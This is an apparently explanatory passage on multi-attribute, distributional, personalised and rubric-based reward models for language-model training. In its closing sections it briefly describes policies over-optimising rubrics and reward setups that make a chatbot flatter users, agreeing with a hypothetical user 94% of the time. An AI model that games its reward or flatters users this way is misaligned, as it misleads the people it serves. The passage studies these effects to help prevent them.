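
Both totals equal 6.5 when $w$ is one half. A ranks first at lower weights, and B ranks first at higher ones. A developer who had only the totals wouldn't know that the ranking depended on the weight. With the separate scores she could see this, but she would still have to choose a weight unless one answer was at least as good as the other on both scores.

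Weighted sums also prevent some answers from ever ranking first. An answer C that scores 6 on both qualities never comes first, because A beats it whenever $w$ is below 0.6 and B beats it whenever $w$ is above one third. C would win if the developer ranked answers by their lowest score. Training a policy requires some rule for ranking answers, so every alternative to a single score must eventually produce a single ranking.

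### Ratings for each attribute

The dataset *HelpSteer* (2023) contains separate ratings of each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a more careful version at NVIDIA, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each. At least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 on each attribute. The researchers then trained a reward model with five outputs by minimising the squared error

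$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s_k$ is the human rating on attribute $k$ and $r_k$ the model's prediction.

Ratings keep information that comparisons discard. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 gets the same "chosen" and "rejected" labels as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also use the same scale for every prompt, so they can show that both answers to a prompt were bad.

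To train a policy, Wang, Dong and colleagues went back to a single number:

$$0.65\,(\text{helpfulness}) + 0.8\,(\text{correctness}) + 0.45\,(\text{coherence}).$$

The researchers picked these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected answers on RewardBench, so RewardBench's creators indirectly set the trade-off. Verbosity got no weight. The policy's answers averaged 1,514 characters before PPO with this reward and 1,497 after, so they didn't get longer as those of Singhal and colleagues' policies had. But PPO lasted only 64 steps, which may have been too few for answers to lengthen. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, the policy's score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspect this was because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions.

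Fixed weights treat a maths question and a request for a poison in the same way. The reward model of Wang, Xiong and colleagues, called ArmoRM, lets the weights depend on the prompt. It predicts 19 ratings, learned from eight datasets, and a small *gating network* reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights $g_k(x)$ that add up to 1. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r_k'(x,y),$$

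where $r_k'$ is the predicted rating after a correction for verbosity. The gate can give safety more weight when a prompt invites harm and less when it asks for help with algebra.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose internal representation it reuses. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on the difficult chat questions and fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on the ordinary ones. ArmoRM was also trained on extra ratings and comparisons, so the separate scores may not account for the whole gain.

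The gate brings back a single ranking. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it on pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same loss that favoured the majority in the Pell Grant case. The gate receives only the prompt, so a rich student and a poor one who ask the same question get the same weights.

Attribute ratings can also improve a reward model that still outputs a single score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network with two outputs, a Bradley-Terry score fitted to comparisons and a set of attribute scores fitted to HelpSteer2 ratings. They optimised small policies on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data, and measured quality with a larger reward model. Their network was less prone to over-optimisation than the alternatives they tested, including ODIN, under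 both PPO and best-of-N with up to 405 samples. They also report that a 7-billion-parameter version trained on the same attribute ratings outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

The Bradley-Terry score alone worked about as well as its average with the attribute scores, so the ratings seem to have helped mainly by changing the representation that both outputs share. Averaging separately trained Bradley-Terry and attribute models gave worse best-of-N results than an ordinary reward model, because the attribute model was weak.

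Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum *average* attribute score, but not a minimum for any one attribute. Answers A and B both average 6.5, although A's honesty score is half of B's.

### A distribution over scores

Unlike attribute ratings, which require the developer to name the attributes in advance, distributional preference learning needs only ordinary comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed it to detect hidden context, such as a student's unrecorded income.

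In one version, the reward model gives each response a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$. The probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is the chance that a draw from the first distribution exceeds a draw from the second,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_1)^2+\sigma(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices. If two means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the better response wins 92% of the time. If one standard deviation is 2, it wins only 69% of the time. Training can therefore recognise a divisive response because its results stay closer to even against strong and weak rivals alike. A second version, the categorical one, spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

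The researchers summarise a whole dataset by the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}.$$

On HH-RLHF, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. The model detected the conflict between the criteria even though it wasn't given the criterion for any label. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets. A developer can therefore use $r^2$ to compare datasets under the same version, but can't interpret a single value on its own. Careless labelling would also lower $r^2$, because it too pulls results towards an even split.

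To rank responses, the developer has to turn each distribution back into a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the 0.01 quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution this is $\mu - 2.33\,\sigma$, so a wide spread lowers a response's score a lot. They tested it on the same jailbreak pairs as before, with reward models trained on both halves of HH-RLHF.

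| Reward model | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that kept a distribution did worse than the single score until the researchers ranked responses by the distribution's low quantile. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with the new scores.

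This kind of caution suits jailbreaks, where the worst case matters most, but it could hurt the students who need the Pell Grant. In the earlier example, most students lose 1 unit from reading about the grant, so the 0.01 quantile is −1 for including it and 0 for leaving it out. The cautious rule therefore leaves it out. The developer has to decide whether to protect the few people a response would harm or the few it would help.

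### A reward for each person

A developer who knows who made each choice can fit a separate reward for every annotator, but each person supplies few labels. Movva and colleagues therefore personalised only the weight on paragraphs versus lists. They estimated the average weights from annotators who had labelled few conversations. They then estimated a personal weight for each annotator who had labelled more, pulling it towards the average unless that annotator's choices indicated otherwise.

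This adjustment improved the AUC on held-out choices by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, picking those whose two answers differed most in formatting gave a larger gain than picking at random. Movva and colleagues think methods that personalise everything at once might predict choices better, but a developer couldn't easily check what such a method had learned about a user's politics.

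Reweighting a standard list of attributes may miss what a person wants. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark for personalised answers, used a reward model to estimate the five HelpSteer2 attributes for each response. The estimates had little correlation with people's choices of the better personalised response. A preference for examples from one's own profession, for instance, can't be represented by any weighting of correctness and verbosity.

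Fitting a separate reward to each user removes the conflict between users only when each can get a different answer. The conflict returns if they all read the same page of advice, or if a request could harm someone other than the person making it. Each user's reward also still ranks responses on a single scale, even though her own wishes may conflict. If a developer fits one reward to each group of users instead, members of the same group may still disagree.

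### Pairwise models that allow cycles

A pairwise preference model takes both responses as input and returns the probability that the first wins. Training minimises $-\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, as before, but the model doesn't have to compute this probability from two separate scores. It can therefore represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A *general preference model* does this more cheaply by giving each response a short list of numbers. In two dimensions, we can place each response at an angle $\theta$ on a circle and set

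$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(k \sin(\theta_2 - \theta_1)\big).$$

With A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and $k = 0.8$, each response beats the next with probability two thirds, as in the earlier cycle.

In the RewardBench comparison by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a pairwise model with 8 billion parameters scored 85.7, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. The pairwise model may have scored higher because processing two answers together makes their differences easier to detect, so the gain doesn't establish that people's preferences form cycles.

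A cycle has no top-ranked response, so the developer needs another way to choose a policy. Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the solution gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, so users who repeat a question may get a different answer. No rival policy can beat this mixture more than half the time.

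When a majority prefers one answer to each alternative, the Nash policy always gives that answer instead of mixing several. If 80% of students prefer an answer without the Pell Grant, the policy always leaves it out. Pairwise models record which answers beat which, but not how much each student stands to gain.

### Asking annotators for reasons

An annotator usually knows something about why she chose an answer. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, collected this information by asking people which of two items they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, and which features had mattered.

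The answers about features enter the loss beside the ordinary comparisons:

$$L = (1-c)\,L_{\text{items}} + c\,L_{\text{features}}.$$

Both parts use the Bradley-Terry model, and equal weights ($c = 0.5$) worked best. The developer can also use the stated reasons to create new labeled pairs. If an annotator doesn't mention a feature, the developer assumes it didn't affect her choice, swaps that feature's values between the two items, and keeps the label.

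An annotator might choose a long, accurate chatbot answer over a short, inaccurate one and give accuracy as her reason. The method would then add a pair in which a short, accurate answer beats a long, inaccurate one, so length would no longer predict the label across the two pairs. This makes length vary independently of accuracy, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend, without a search for real examples.

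Peng, Sun and colleagues tested the method on choices between mushrooms and between flights, with rewards that were weighted sums of six or eight known features. The method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one feature mattered. In a study with 36 people, those who compared mushrooms and gave reasons did not report significantly more frustration (p = 0.19) or take significantly longer (p = 0.41) than those who only compared mushrooms. People who compared every feature without giving reasons did take longer (p = 0.03). With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an increase in effort.

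The researchers gave participants in that study a reward function to follow, so participants knew the correct reasons for their choices, but real annotators may not know theirs. Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone affects which errors people report. An annotator swayed by tone might sincerely name accuracy as the reason, and the method would then create labels from a false explanation. Text also has features that a program can't simply swap, such as toxicity, an example given by Peng, Sun and colleagues.

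### Written rubrics as rewards

With a rubric, the developer writes the reasons herself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rewards built from several criteria that can differ for every prompt. If $c_k(x,y)$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, a simple version is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

An automatic check against a known answer is the special case with one criterion. For other criteria, an AI judge usually decides whether the response meets them, and reinforcement learning then uses the total as the reward.

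A rubric for the college-admissions chatbot could give 0.5 for answering the question, 0.3 for mentioning need-based aid when the student's income is unknown, and 0.2 for leaving out anything most students don't need. An answer that mentions the Pell Grant would get 0.8 and one that doesn't would get 0.7, although 80% of students would vote for the one that doesn't. The developer's choice of weights determines the ranking instead of the students' votes, and swapping the last two weights would reverse it.

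Rubrics can also add detail to the reward when a task has a correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics outperformed using either alone, and other work that penalises faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when it reaches the right answer. But a policy can over-optimise a rubric too, as one did in the medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*.

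### Whether separate scores remove spurious features

Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped that separate scores would expose a reward model's preference for length and let a developer remove it. This works only if the preference stays inside one score. Suppose raters give longer answers an extra $b$ points on every attribute. For weights that add up to 1,

$$\sum_k w_k\,(s_k + b) = \sum_k w_k s_k + b,$$

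so no choice of weights removes the bonus. ArmoRM had a problem of this kind, because most of its 19 ratings correlated strongly with verbosity. Its designers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the correlation became zero on UltraFeedback. Lamparth and colleagues' criticism applies here too, since a zero correlation on those responses doesn't guarantee one on the responses that an optimised policy writes.

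Ratings can also show a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences the rating of each attribute. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowd workers who rated several criteria at once gave less varied scores than those who rated one at a time, which the paper interprets as a likely halo effect.

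When the halo effect is strong, changing the weights may not change which answer wins. In this example, answer A scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and answer B scores 5 and 8. If a rater moves each honesty score halfway towards the helpfulness score, both honesty scores become 6.5. A then wins at every weight on honesty below 1, so a developer who raises the weight to 0.9 to get more honest answers will still get A.

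Ratings of two qualities can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because the qualities themselves may be related. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, but this may be because wrong answers are rarely helpful. The evidence for a halo effect is stronger when the ratings are much more correlated for one kind of judge than for another on the same material. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.979 between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores when it produced them together, compared with 0.315 for human scores.

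*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo in essay grading as the correlation between scores on different criteria that remained after removing what real differences between essays could explain. Asking six AI judges about each criterion in a separate request lowered the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. When AI judges and trained people graded the same essays on the same traits, no AI judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. That comparison was exploratory and reversed an earlier result, so it leaves open whether AI judges or people show more halo. For developers who use rubrics, separate requests are an easy but partial precaution.

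Sunkavalli also found that judges with similar correlations to human grades differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A judge that deducts the same amount from every answer to a prompt doesn't change their ranking. But on two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on better essays than on weaker ones, which narrows the gaps between scores and can change which answer wins. If a judge compressed the honesty gap between A and B from 4 points to 2, B would need a weight on honesty above two thirds to win, instead of above one half. Updating a judge changed its average severity by as much as 133 points, so a developer who replaces the judge during training can't directly compare scores from before and after.

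The criteria themselves can favour a spurious feature however accurately the judge applies them, as they did when rubrics for supportiveness increased sycophancy.

Personal rewards can also amplify a user's mild preference for agreement. Suppose a user chooses agreement over correction 60% of the time, and the base policy agrees with her in 20% of its answers. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to her choices favours agreement by 0.41, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy agrees 94% of the time. In a shared reward, the choices of people who prefer correction could have offset hers.

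The developer would then have less chance to notice this from her later choices. The share of random answer pairs in which one answer agrees with her and the other corrects her falls from 32% to 12%, so it becomes harder to measure which she prefers. These figures are hypothetical, and Movva and colleagues did not test whether personal rewards create the echo chambers they warn of.

### Auditing and steering

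Separate scores are useful even when they are biased, because a developer can inspect them during training. For example, a model might move from answer B, which scores 5 for helpfulness and 8 for honesty, to an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty. With equal weights, the average rises from 6.5 to 7 even though the honesty score halves. If the developer recorded only the average, she would see an improvement. Recording both scores would let her notice the drop in honesty and stop the training, provided the honesty score measures honesty.

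Gated rewards are harder to audit. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can analyse each of ArmoRM's 19 scores separately and look for conflicts between them, but it can't reduce the final reward to one fixed direction inside the model because the gate changes the weights with every prompt. An auditor who finds that honesty has enough weight on medical questions therefore still has to check legal questions.

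Attribute ratings also let a developer ask for a particular amount of something. In a method called SteerLM, a policy receives target ratings along with the prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained it towards

$$\pi(y \mid x, a) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $a$ is the list of target ratings and $P(a \mid x,y)$ is the probability, under the reward model, that response $y$ has those ratings. They requested the maximum of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but found that 2 worked better than 4 for complexity and verbosity. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers out of 10, the policy scored 8.28, compared with 7.96 before this training and 8.13 with PPO. The gain is small and depends on an AI judge, but the request for a middling length is one that "chosen" and "rejected" labels can't express.
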